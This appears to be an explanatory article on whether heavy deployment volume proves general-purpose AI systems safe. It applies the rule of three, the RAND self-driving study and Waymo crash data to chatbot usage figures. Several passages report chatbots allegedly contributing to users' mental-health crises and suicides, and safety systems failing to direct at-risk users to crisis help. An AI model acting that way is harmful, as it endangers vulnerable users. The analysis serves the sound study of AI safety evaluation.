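# Deployment volume as safety evidence for general-purpose AI systems

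## What is being claimed when heavy use is offered as proof of safety?

A general-purpose AI system is a program that will attempt almost any task a person can put into words. People use these systems to fix spreadsheets, make sense of blood tests, write software and talk through a divorce. Two of the most widely used, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, now have more than a billion users each.

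Developers test general-purpose AI systems before release, but no set of tests comes near the range of things that a billion people will type, so the systems' history of use is an obvious place to look for evidence of safety. People come to trust other technologies this way. There is better evidence of safety for a drug that ten million patients have taken without a run of unexplained deaths than for one released last month, and it seems natural to apply the same reasoning to a chatbot.

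The strongest version of the argument starts with the very large number of people who have used these systems, some of them since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. The users include teenagers, criminals and people in despair as well as office workers, so the systems have been used in most of the situations where they might do damage. Serious harm is also hard to hide, because a death brings in relatives, police, lawyers and reporters, and a large cyberattack or a disease outbreak would bring in governments. If the systems often caused such harm, many cases would have come to light by now. They have not, so the systems must cause it rarely.

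Heavy use can rule out harm rates that no affordable test could, and it does so through real use rather than the cases testers thought of. If one conversation in a million ended in a death, a billion conversations would lead to a thousand deaths, and a service with a billion weekly users has at least a billion conversations a week. A laboratory test with a few hundred prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that rare.

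### Who makes the argument

In April 2025 Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage and asked why people had left the company's safety team. "I would really point to our track record," Altman answered, according to The Singju Post's transcript, adding that about 10% of the world used OpenAI's systems and that the company was very proud of its safety record. Anderson replied that "track record isn't the issue" because the fear is of a power that grows exponentially and might go badly wrong on a single day. Anderson wanted to know whether anyone could shut things down quickly.

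Investors have made the same case in print. Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, recalled in the December opinion piece *a16z partner Martin Casado* that many people had called OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release. He wrote that models many times more powerful "have been in production for years with minimal effects on the threat landscape", and that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". He supported the second claim with examples of cars that drive more safely than people and computers that diagnose better than doctors. Those are different systems from the successors of GPT-2, so their records are not evidence that those successors are safe.

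In *The death of humanity*, AI founder Stephen Messer (2026) applied the reasoning to jobs. He argued in October 2026 that, three years into mass adoption, unemployment in the United States had stayed at about 4.3 to 4.5 percent and the predicted collapse of work had not come. Unemployment is a different kind of damage from the deaths and disasters at issue here, but the argument has the same form and is as tempting to stretch. To a string of questions about whether AI will replace people, end jobs or end humanity, Messer answers, "Not this year. Not next year," but the unemployment rate has very little bearing on whether AI will end humanity.

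OpenAI also makes a different argument that readers can easily mistake for this one: a developer learns how to make its systems safe by releasing them to the public gradually. Around 2022, after two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI wrote of "insights we couldn't have gained without the experience of real-world deployment". One was that misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most. OpenAI's later statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, calls this policy iterative deployment and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

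That is a claim about learning, and it works best when things go wrong on a small scale and the developer notices and repairs them, whereas the argument from heavy use works best when nothing goes wrong. A company can hold both views without contradiction, but an incident that supports the claim about learning counts against the argument from heavy use. On the TED stage, Altman moved from the argument from heavy use to the claim about learning within a minute. After Anderson objected, he stopped citing the track record and spoke of releasing systems step by step and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

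### What counts as serious harm

Serious harm here means death, grave injury or illness, or large-scale damage to which an AI system contributed. It doesn't include ordinary errors, such as inventing a book title or botching a sum, and nobody argues that the systems are safe because they never make them. A few hundred conversations are enough to study ordinary errors because they will contain plenty. Volume matters for serious harm because it is rare enough that a small sample will usually contain none. Fewer ordinary errors also don't guarantee less serious harm. A system could get better at sums every year and still give dangerous answers to the handful of people who ask about poisons.

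The definition covers events of very different sizes, and much of the appeal of the argument from heavy use comes from failing to distinguish between them. Nobody has pointed to a chatbot conversation that led to thousands of deaths, but people have blamed chatbots for individual deaths. Seven lawsuits were filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, according to First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*. Three came from people who said that ChatGPT had provoked their mental health crises, and the other four were over suicides blamed on ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at sixteen in April 2025, have also sued.

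A lawsuit is an allegation, and it is possible to read too much into cases like these. The writer Andy Masley argues that a product with a billion weekly users will have many mentally ill users, and that their illness will show in how they use it, as it would with other products. Masley admits he is working from very rough guesses, but his general point is sound. With that many users, some will die by suicide in any given week whether or not the chatbot had any part in it.

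If some tragedies among users are certain to happen by coincidence, a tragedy that the chatbot helped to cause can be mistaken for one of them. Much harm will also go unrecorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that harmful replies seldom enter public databases of AI incidents unless physical harm followed. Showing that there has been no known catastrophe therefore does not establish that there has been no serious harm.

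### From a count of uses to a rate of harm

To turn "it has been fine so far" into something checkable, one needs a few terms.

Exposure is the amount of use in which a harm could have happened. For cars, the natural unit is the mile. For AI systems, exposure could be measured in conversations, hours of use, tasks carried out with software tools, or tokens (the pieces of text, often a bit shorter than a word, that language models read and write). The harm rate is the number of serious harms divided by the exposure. Ten deaths in a thousand conversations would be far more alarming than ten in a trillion, so it is hard to judge a system's safety from the number of incidents or the number of users alone.

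A harm rate is always measured over a particular usage mix, meaning a distribution of users, tasks and settings. A chatbot that mostly helps with homework may have an excellent safety record, but that record would provide little evidence that the same chatbot is safe in a psychiatric ward.

A usage record also belongs to a particular model version, meaning one fixed combination of the trained model, the standing instructions it runs under, the tools it can use and the safeguards around it. "ChatGPT" is a brand name that has covered many of these versions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) samples real conversations from GPT-5 between August and November 2025, GPT-5.1 from mid-November to early December, GPT-5.2 from then until the end of January 2026, and GPT-5.4 in March. A total of ChatGPT conversations over those eight months therefore combines the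 records of at least four systems.

The last term is the upper confidence bound. When nobody has seen a harm, this is the highest harm rate still compatible with the observations at a stated level of confidence, usually 95%. A higher rate would have been very likely to produce at least one observed case. The observations don't show that the rate is zero, because a rare harm may not have turned up yet.

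In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with a mental-health AI, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for users at risk of suicide or self-harm whom the system had failed to direct to crisis help. Finding none in these 600 puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate at about one in 200 conversations. That might be reassuring for a service with a few thousand conversations, but at a million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly five thousand failures daily.

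The same discipline applies to laboratory tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which examines tests that try to provoke harmful output, gives the example of a benchmark for a type of request where the true harm rate is one in 10,000. A laboratory that ran the benchmark and saw no harmful outputs could claim only that the rate is below one in 174, and the paper recommends reporting that ceiling instead of the absence of harmful outputs. The ceiling in this example is more than fifty times the true rate. Because a ceiling only limits how high the rate could be, people who quote it as an estimate of the actual rate have misread it, whether they are arguing that a system is safe or that it is dangerous.

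### Three claims that travel together

People who cite a safe record usually want it to support more than one conclusion, and the conclusions need different evidence.

One claim is that past harm was rare. Supporting it requires a decent count of how much the system has been used and some confidence that serious harms became known when they happened. With both, the claim is statistically reasonable, in the same way that enough accident-free miles can put an upper limit on the accident rate of a fleet of cars. Casado's remark about the threat landscape is mostly a claim of this sort, but Casado gives no count.

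*The next period will be safe.* Here the past rate has to carry on, and that takes an extra assumption: that the model versions, the usage mix and the surrounding world stay much as they were. Criminals get better at using a tool. A new group of users arrives, or a company connects the chatbot to its customers' bank accounts. Carlos Orsi (2026), in *So, what's the beef with AI?*, uses the label "so far so good fallacy" for reasoning that skips this step. Orsi also remarks that people who shrug off doomsday predictions will "be wrong exactly once", after which nobody will be left to correct them. That applies only to the most extreme harms. If a disaster would leave no one to look back, then everyone who ever looks back finds a clean record, whether the danger was large or small. Ordinary serious harms leave plenty of survivors to count them, and for those a clean record does carry information.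 (Orsi, for what it's worth, does not really take the talk of human extinction within ten years seriously.)

*The next model will be safe.* This claim assumes that the new model resembles the old one in whatever respects kept the old one harmless. That assumption is hard to rely on, because developers release new models so that they can do more. A model too weak to help anyone design a pathogen will have a spotless record on pathogens, but the reason for that record no longer applies to a successor strong enough to help. OpenAI concedes much of this in its statement of principles, which describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

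In their exchange, Altman offered evidence that past harm was rare, while Anderson was asking about models that did not exist yet. Both could be right, and neither remark answers the other. Altman came close to acknowledging this later in the reply, when he said that systems that act on a user's behalf bring "a whole big category of new things we have to learn to address".

### How much use there is

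On 2 November 2026 Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly active users, up 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* reports that a month later the company said the number had passed 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million of them paying. It had been 900 million in February, and when Altman appealed to the track record in April 2025, the latest public figure was 500 million. That is about 6% of the world's population, so the 10% cited on stage was either a looser count or a newer one. Because growth has been so fast, a large part of ChatGPT's total use is recent, and many of its users are new.

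A weekly active user is someone who used the service at least once in the week. Someone who asked for one recipe and someone who talked to the chatbot for six hours every night each count as one user, although their risks of harm are very different. The measure also does not show how many messages people send. If being active takes at least one message, 1.2 billion weekly users send at least 170 million messages a day on average, and the true number is surely many times that.

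Google reports monthly users, a looser measure because one visit in thirty days is enough. Its Gemini app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026 and passed one billion by 11 August, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026), which notes that Google gave no exact figure. Adding Google's billion to OpenAI's 1.2 billion would be a mistake because the periods differ and many people use both.

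Much of the traffic comes from other companies' software, which calls the models directly through an application programming interface (API) rather than a chat window. This traffic is usually measured in tokens. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google's API traffic had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That rate amounts to about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month. Gemini 4 Neon alone processed 100 trillion tokens between its launch on 18 November and 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026).

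The Neon figure improves on the user counts by covering one named model instead of a whole brand, but it is still a very loose measure of exposure. Neon can take in up to a million tokens at once, so 100 trillion tokens could be 100 million requests of a million tokens each or 100 billion requests of a thousand tokens each. The second case has a thousand times as many occasions on which something could have gone wrong.

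## How do accident-free miles put a limit on an accident rate?

It is easier to see how a clean record limits a harm rate with cars than with chatbots, because everyone measures a car's exposure in miles and a fatal crash is hard to miss. Engineers have also argued for a decade about what the mileage of self-driving cars proves, so they have already found most of the pitfalls. The serious harms here are deaths and injuries in crashes.

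### From clean miles to a ceiling

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile. The probability that it drives one mile without a fatal crash is 1 − p, for two miles it is (1 − p)², and for n miles it is (1 − p)^n. If p were one in a million, the car would have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a fatal crash, so doing so would be poor evidence that p is lower. Its chance of driving three million miles without one would be only about 5%.

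The upper confidence bound comes from turning this around. Somebody who has seen n clean miles asks which values of p would have made such a record a one-in-twenty fluke or rarer, and rules those values out. The dividing line is the p for which

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

Since ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p for small p, n is about 3/p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n units of exposure with no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/n. For example, clinicians found no failures in 600 conversations with a mental-health AI, which gave an upper bound of one in 200.

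The three comes from choosing 95% confidence. It would be 4.6 at 99% and 0.7 at 50%, so a ceiling is hard to interpret without its confidence level.

The 95% means that someone who applied the rule to a great many systems would set the ceiling too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that one particular car's true rate lies below the ceiling. To calculate that probability, you have to start with some belief about the car.

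### How many miles are enough?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. It used the record of human drivers as its benchmark. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads over nearly three trillion miles of driving, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That figure comes from putting the human rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, into the formula. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Any death would raise the required mileage above 275 million.

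Real fleets will have some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. The precision of the estimate depends more on the number of deaths than on the miles. A count of random events typically varies by about its square root, so the relative error shrinks as the count grows. At 95% confidence, the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so an error of 20% requires 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths would be expected over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 400 years to drive.

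They then asked what it would take to show that the cars are better than people. Write h for the human death rate and r for the fleet's true rate. The mileage needed is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))².

The 1.645 limits the risk of declaring the cars safer when they aren't to 5%, and the 0.842 gives a fleet that really is safer an 80% chance of passing the test. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths than people, the test requires 11 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces that to 5 billion, but then a safer fleet has only an even chance of passing. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, small improvements take impractically many miles to prove. Kalra and Paddock put the figure for a 5% improvement at 215 billion.

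Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, we would need about 580 million miles of its driving for a better than four-in-five chance of proving it safer. This figure comes from an exact calculation on the same assumptions, because the formula is an approximation that breaks down when a fleet has only a handful of deaths.

The same questions are far easier to answer for injuries and crashes, which are more common:

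| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

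Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot test-drive their way to proof of safety before release, at least where deaths are concerned.

### The next equal period

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what a failure-free record implies about the future. They were concerned with software for uses such as aircraft, where the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They concluded that if a system has run for some time without failing and you know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

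To derive this, let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. A system with that rate gets through t₀ hours without failing with probability e^(−λt₀), which is (1 − p)^n again, with time flowing continuously instead of in separate miles. Littlewood and Strigini represent ignorance by treating every value of λ as equally likely at the start. They then apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, which weights each value by how well it predicted the clean run. The updated belief is t₀e^(−λt₀), so low rates stay credible and high rates fade away. The chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt) averaged over that belief:

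∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a period t₀ without an accident, the probability of a further period t without one is 50% when t equals t₀, 99% when t is a hundredth of t₀, and 9% when t is ten times t₀.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting belief is "rather unrealistic". Another common way to express ignorance, which gives more weight to low rates, raises the chance of surviving an equal period to about 71%, so nobody should rely much on the exact figure of one half. But a modest accident-free run can leave you close to certain only if you were close to certain beforehand, which would require other evidence.

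The rule of three gives much the same result without requiring a starting belief about the rate. After n miles without an accident, the rate could still be as high as 3/n per mile. At that rate, the next n miles would produce three accidents on average, so up to three accidents remain plausible over the same distance that has just been driven without any.

The limit of three applies to the average number of events, so the actual count could be higher by chance. To limit the count, we can consider two equal periods with k events between them. If each event is equally likely to fall in either period, the chance that all of them fall in the later one is 1/2^k. This is 6% for four events and 3% for five, so at the usual 5% threshold four events are just about plausible and five are not. Littlewood and Strigini's starting belief also gives a chance of 1/2^k for at least k events in the period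 after an equally long clean one. As Ladkin remarked when engineers returned to the RAND study in 2025, similar calculations hold in both frequentist and Bayesian statistics.

An equal period here means one with equal exposure, such as the same number of miles, so it can be short in calendar time when use is growing quickly. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Those miles took years, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, but it drove over 127 million more in the next nine months.

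How strong a reliability claim can be depends on how much failure-free operation someone can feasibly observe, which Littlewood and Strigini left readers to judge. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny ever setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody can show that software is reliable, although readers have often credited their 1993 paper with one.

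### What has to hold for the arithmetic to work

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same chance of an accident, so the car and its software must stay the same from the first mile to the last. Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, says that changing one line of code invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Koopman (2025), in the same thread, says more cautiously that every update "potentially" invalidates such a claim.

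The mix of uses also has to stay stable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

The trials also have to be independent. In April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go stopped all over Wuhan at the same time, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. If one fault can simultaneously stop a thousand cars running identical software, a million miles driven by those cars are not a million independent trials. The miles are still good evidence about ordinary collisions, but for faults that affect the whole fleet at once, days in service are probably a better measure of exposure than miles.

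Finally, somebody has to see every failure, or the real ceiling will be higher than 3/n. Self-driving cars meet this condition fairly well because American regulators require companies to report their crashes, but the totals depend heavily on what counts as a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, reviewed 736 crashes that companies reported between 2021 and 2024 and judged that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have told the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Human drivers also fail to report about a third of the crashes in which someone is hurt, so the raw totals for self-driving cars and human drivers aren't comparable.

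These conditions rarely all hold, as Strigini (2025) concedes in the mailing-list thread. The calculation is still worth doing because it describes the best possible case. If a record couldn't support a claim even if the system and its surroundings never changed, it can't support that claim in the real world.

### Why only a hundred cars?

On the same list in December, Jones (2025) accepted Kalra and Paddock's multiplication but called the 400-year figure "just silly" because it assumes only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for one hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

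Strigini answered that Jones had changed the question. Kalra and Paddock asked how anyone could show, when only test fleets exist, that a vehicle is safe enough to allow into mass use. Jones asked whether a vehicle already in mass use has turned out to be safe. Strigini drew a comparison with airliners. Regulators can see from the statistics that most large types have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will be like the others or will be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

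Strigini is right about what the RAND study asked. A larger fleet shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the mileage required. The 8.8 billion miles were calculated as the distance over which 96 people would die if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. Jones's fleet would produce its estimate in 14 years, but those deaths would happen on public roads before anyone knew how dangerous the cars were.

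But Jones is right that a hundred cars is no longer a useful benchmark for evidence gathered after release. Waymo now drives around 50 million miles every three months, more than twice what the imaginary fleet would drive in a year. Even at that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take over 40 years. ChatGPT's record is the kind Jones has in mind, because mass use came before the counting, but a developer faces Strigini's question again with each new model.

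Jones also complained that Kalra and Paddock had not tried to connect their numbers to human accidents, and seemed to have picked numbers to fit a conclusion. This is wrong about the death rate, which Kalra and Paddock show they calculated by dividing a year's road deaths by a year's miles. They did pick the fleet size, but they say it was larger than any they knew of at the time.

### Where Waymo's record stands

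By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its safety data page compares the crashes in those miles with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, excluding freeways. The page counts every crash of the relevant severity involving a Waymo vehicle, regardless of fault.

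The result for injuries is conclusive. Waymo's percentages imply about 183 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had. Crashes that set off an airbag were also 82% lower. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, with three where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but the gap is wide enough that this hardly matters. The rule of three divides 3 by the miles driven when no harms have occurred, and that 3 rises to 4.7 after one event, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. Dividing 7.8 by 271.3 million miles gives a ceiling of about 0.03 serious crashes per million miles, a seventh of the human rate of 0.21. A few cases could be missing, because Waymo classes a crash as unknown when it can't get the police report in time, but it would take dozens of them to close the gap.

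These are a company's figures about its own product, and Koopman warns that such companies have an incentive to choose a flattering human baseline. The IIHS study, a useful check on these figures, covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers, very close to Waymo's own result. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

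Waymo's data support weaker conclusions when split by city, crash type or road type. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would have had, but over only 8.6 million miles. By the rule of three, zero crashes over that distance puts an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles on the crash rate, well above the human rate there of 0.22. A fleet no safer than the local drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo's nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag are also not a statistically significant improvement on the 13 that human drivers would have had. Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison there yet, and none of its five areas gets much snow. The totals also combine many software releases.

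Waymo says that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone. Its 271 million miles are almost exactly the 275 million in the RAND study, but the RAND figure applies only to mileage without a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a columnist and former adviser to the company who says Waymo was "apparently not at fault". A count that ignores fault still has to include the death, and one death raises the ceiling on the death rate to at least 1.7 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers.

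That comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to Waymo. The human figure divides deaths by the miles of every vehicle on the road, so when two cars collide, the miles of both are counted. Waymo's total includes only its own miles. Correcting for this would raise the human figure, but it is hard to say whether by enough without local death rates calculated the same way.

Some critics of the RAND study argue that the focus on deaths is unnecessary, because a car that is much better than people at avoiding minor crashes is very likely better at avoiding fatal ones too. They would therefore use the plentiful data on injuries in place of the scarce data on deaths. This argument has some merit, since it would be surprising if a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes killed more people than human drivers do.

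Waymo's figures show that estimating serious crashes from less severe ones can be far off. Among human drivers in its areas, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three, so the estimate would have overstated its serious crashes about threefold. That error was on the side of caution, but a machine that fails in unfamiliar ways could just as well have few minor crashes and a high share of deadly ones. Ruling that out requires counting deaths, which takes hundreds of millions more miles.

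## What do billions of conversations without a known catastrophe show?

Waymo took years to drive 271 million miles without a human driver. A chatbot with a billion conversations a day reaches 271 million in six and a half hours. At that volume, the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of conversations without a known catastrophe, gives an extremely low upper bound on the catastrophe rate per conversation.

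### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has one billion conversations a day for 60 days and that none of them contributes to a catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills many people. Suppose too that someone would have detected any such catastrophe and traced it to the chatbot. The example counts catastrophes rather than individual deaths because lawsuits over suicides put a count of zero deaths in dispute.

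The exposure is 60 × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁰ conversations, so the 95% upper confidence bound is

3 / (6 × 10¹⁰) = 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per conversation,

or one catastrophe in 20 billion conversations.

A billion conversations a day is realistic for the largest services. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's just over 700 million weekly users were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. At the same rate per user, the 1.2 billion weekly users that IT之家 reported in November 2026 would send about 4.3 billion messages a day, or roughly a billion conversations if each has four messages.

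The next 60 days would bring another 60 billion conversations. At the ceiling rate, these would lead to three catastrophes on average, just as a car with a clean record could plausibly have three accidents over the same distance again. Over a year, the same rate would lead to about 18.

Eighteen is an upper limit rather than a forecast. The matching lower limit is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes for samples with no harms.

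### A tiny rate and a large total

At a failure rate of one in 20 billion conversations, a chatbot that has 365 billion conversations a year would average about 18 failures a year. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) likewise multiplies a failure rate by the amount of use to predict how many failures a deployed model will have. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) expects events that testers would almost never see to occur with "non-negligible frequency" in public use, because the volume of use is so large.

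The enormous volume turns out to have no effect on the ceiling for the yearly total. Let v be the number of conversations a day and d the number of clean days. The ceiling on the rate is 3/(vd) and a year contains 365v conversations, so the ceiling on the total is

365v × 3/(vd) = 1,095/d.

The upper bound on catastrophes per year doesn't depend on how many conversations a chatbot has each day. After 60 days without a catastrophe, the bound is about 18 a year whether the chatbot has a thousand conversations a day or a billion. The busier chatbot's upper bound per conversation is a million times lower, but it has a million times as many conversations.

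If use stays constant, the yearly ceiling falls only as the period without a catastrophe gets longer. Lowering it to one catastrophe in ten years would take 30 years without one. Growth makes this harder. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by a fifth in the two months before November 2026, and if conversations grew at the same rate, the ceiling for the following 60 days would be 3.6 catastrophes instead of three. If use had doubled every year since ChatGPT opened in late 2022, all its conversations so far would equal about 16 months of use at today's volume. Four years without a catastrophe would then leave a ceiling of about two a year, even if the model had never changed.

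The true rate may be far below the ceiling, but 60 days without a known catastrophe are weak evidence that it is. If the rate were a tenth of the ceiling, or one catastrophe in 200 billion conversations, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 26% over 60 days and 84% over a year. This chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate per conversation and n is the number of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines the risks of many queries in the same way.

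A chatbot this dangerous would get through 60 days without a catastrophe 74% of the time. If you initially thought this rate and a rate of zero were equally likely, you should still give the higher rate a 43% chance after seeing the clean record. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* derives the same pattern for laboratory tests, where a clean result of a given size should change your mind less the rarer the harm is.

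A ceiling of 18 a year is more reassuring for some harms than for others. Eighteen individual deaths a year would be very few among more than a billion users, but 18 catastrophes would be intolerable, so a clean record that can't rule them out offers little reassurance.

### What the volume does settle

For more frequent harms, the argument from heavy use is as strong as its supporters think. If people notice a harm whenever it happens, three million conversations without a case are enough to put its rate below one in a million with 95% confidence. This chatbot has that many conversations in under five minutes. If the harm does occur once in a million conversations, there will be about a thousand cases a day. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes 96 cases, as it does for car crashes, and those would arrive in about two hours and twenty minutes.

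By comparison, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines eight laboratory test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. A system with a harm rate of one in a million would have a 99.8% chance of answering all 2,100 without a harmful output. With 100,000 prompts, which the paper takes as the limit of what is feasible, the chance would still be 90%.

So ordinary chatbot use leads to fewer than one catastrophe per billion conversations, provided that catastrophes would have come to light. Someone who had 50 conversations in the 60 days faced at most a one in 400 million chance that any of them would contribute to a catastrophe.

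### Tokens, conversations or users?

The same 60 days can produce ceilings that look very different, depending on the exposure unit. The table assumes that the chatbot has 1.2 billion users and that an average conversation is four messages, 1,000 tokens and five minutes long.

| Exposure unit | Exposure in 60 days | Ceiling with no catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 trillion | one in 20 trillion |
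| Messages | 240 billion | one in 80 billion |
| Conversations | 60 billion | one in 20 billion |
| User-hours | 5 billion | one in 1.7 billion |
| Users | 1.2 billion | one in 400 million |

Multiplying each upper limit by its own exposure always gives three catastrophes. A company that wanted to impress people could therefore describe the record with the figure per token, while a critic could describe the same record with the figure per user.

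The choice of unit can decide which of two systems looks safer. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared the use of ChatGPT and Codex, an OpenAI tool that people give whole tasks, often in programming. Among individual account holders, fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced 16.5% of the output tokens from the two products. In organisations outside OpenAI, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens.

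This example uses the real usage shares but a hypothetical 100 serious injuries to individual account holders in that period, five linked to Codex and 95 to ChatGPT. Per user, Codex would look about five times as dangerous as ChatGPT, because its roughly 1% of users had 5% of the injuries. Per token, it would look nearly four times as safe, because its 16.5% of tokens accounted for only 5% of the injuries.

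The unit of exposure should match how the harm happens. Harm from a single bad answer can be counted per message or per conversation. A delusion that deepens over weeks of nightly conversations is better counted per user or per user-hour, and the risk that an agent might delete a company's records is best counted per task.

Tokens are usually a poor unit for measuring harm rates, because their number can change for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes improvements to how the software around its GPT-5.6 Sol model retained earlier reasoning and managed context. On one benchmark, these improvements cut output tokens to a sixth without changing the model. If harms per task had stayed the same, the harm rate per token would have risen sixfold. Token counts also give heavy users a lot of weight. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports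 that the top tenth of firms by AI usage generate 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January.

Rates per user are also hard to interpret because people's habits change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on a 0.1% sample of users who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start. If the risk per message stayed constant, the daily risk per user would have risen by half. The sample excludes users under 18 and users OpenAI had banned, so it doesn't show how exposure grows in these two groups, where serious harm is a particular worry.

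Harms and exposure also need to be counted in the same unit. When Anthropic tested Claude 2, it sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. But users receive individual responses, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that nobody can calculate the rate per response because Anthropic didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

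The definition of harm can change a comparison just as much. In Broadwater's tests with safety-related prompts, Google's small model Gemma 3N gave about four times as many harmful replies as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Also counting failures to refuse raised the ratio to eleven, and counting gibberish replies too lowered it to two and a half.

### Most conversations could never have caused the harm

People mostly use chatbots for everyday things. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that three-quarters of the 1.5 million conversations studied were about practical guidance, finding information or writing. Very few of these could have contributed to a catastrophe, whatever the chatbot replied, so including them in the exposure overstates how many opportunities there were for one.

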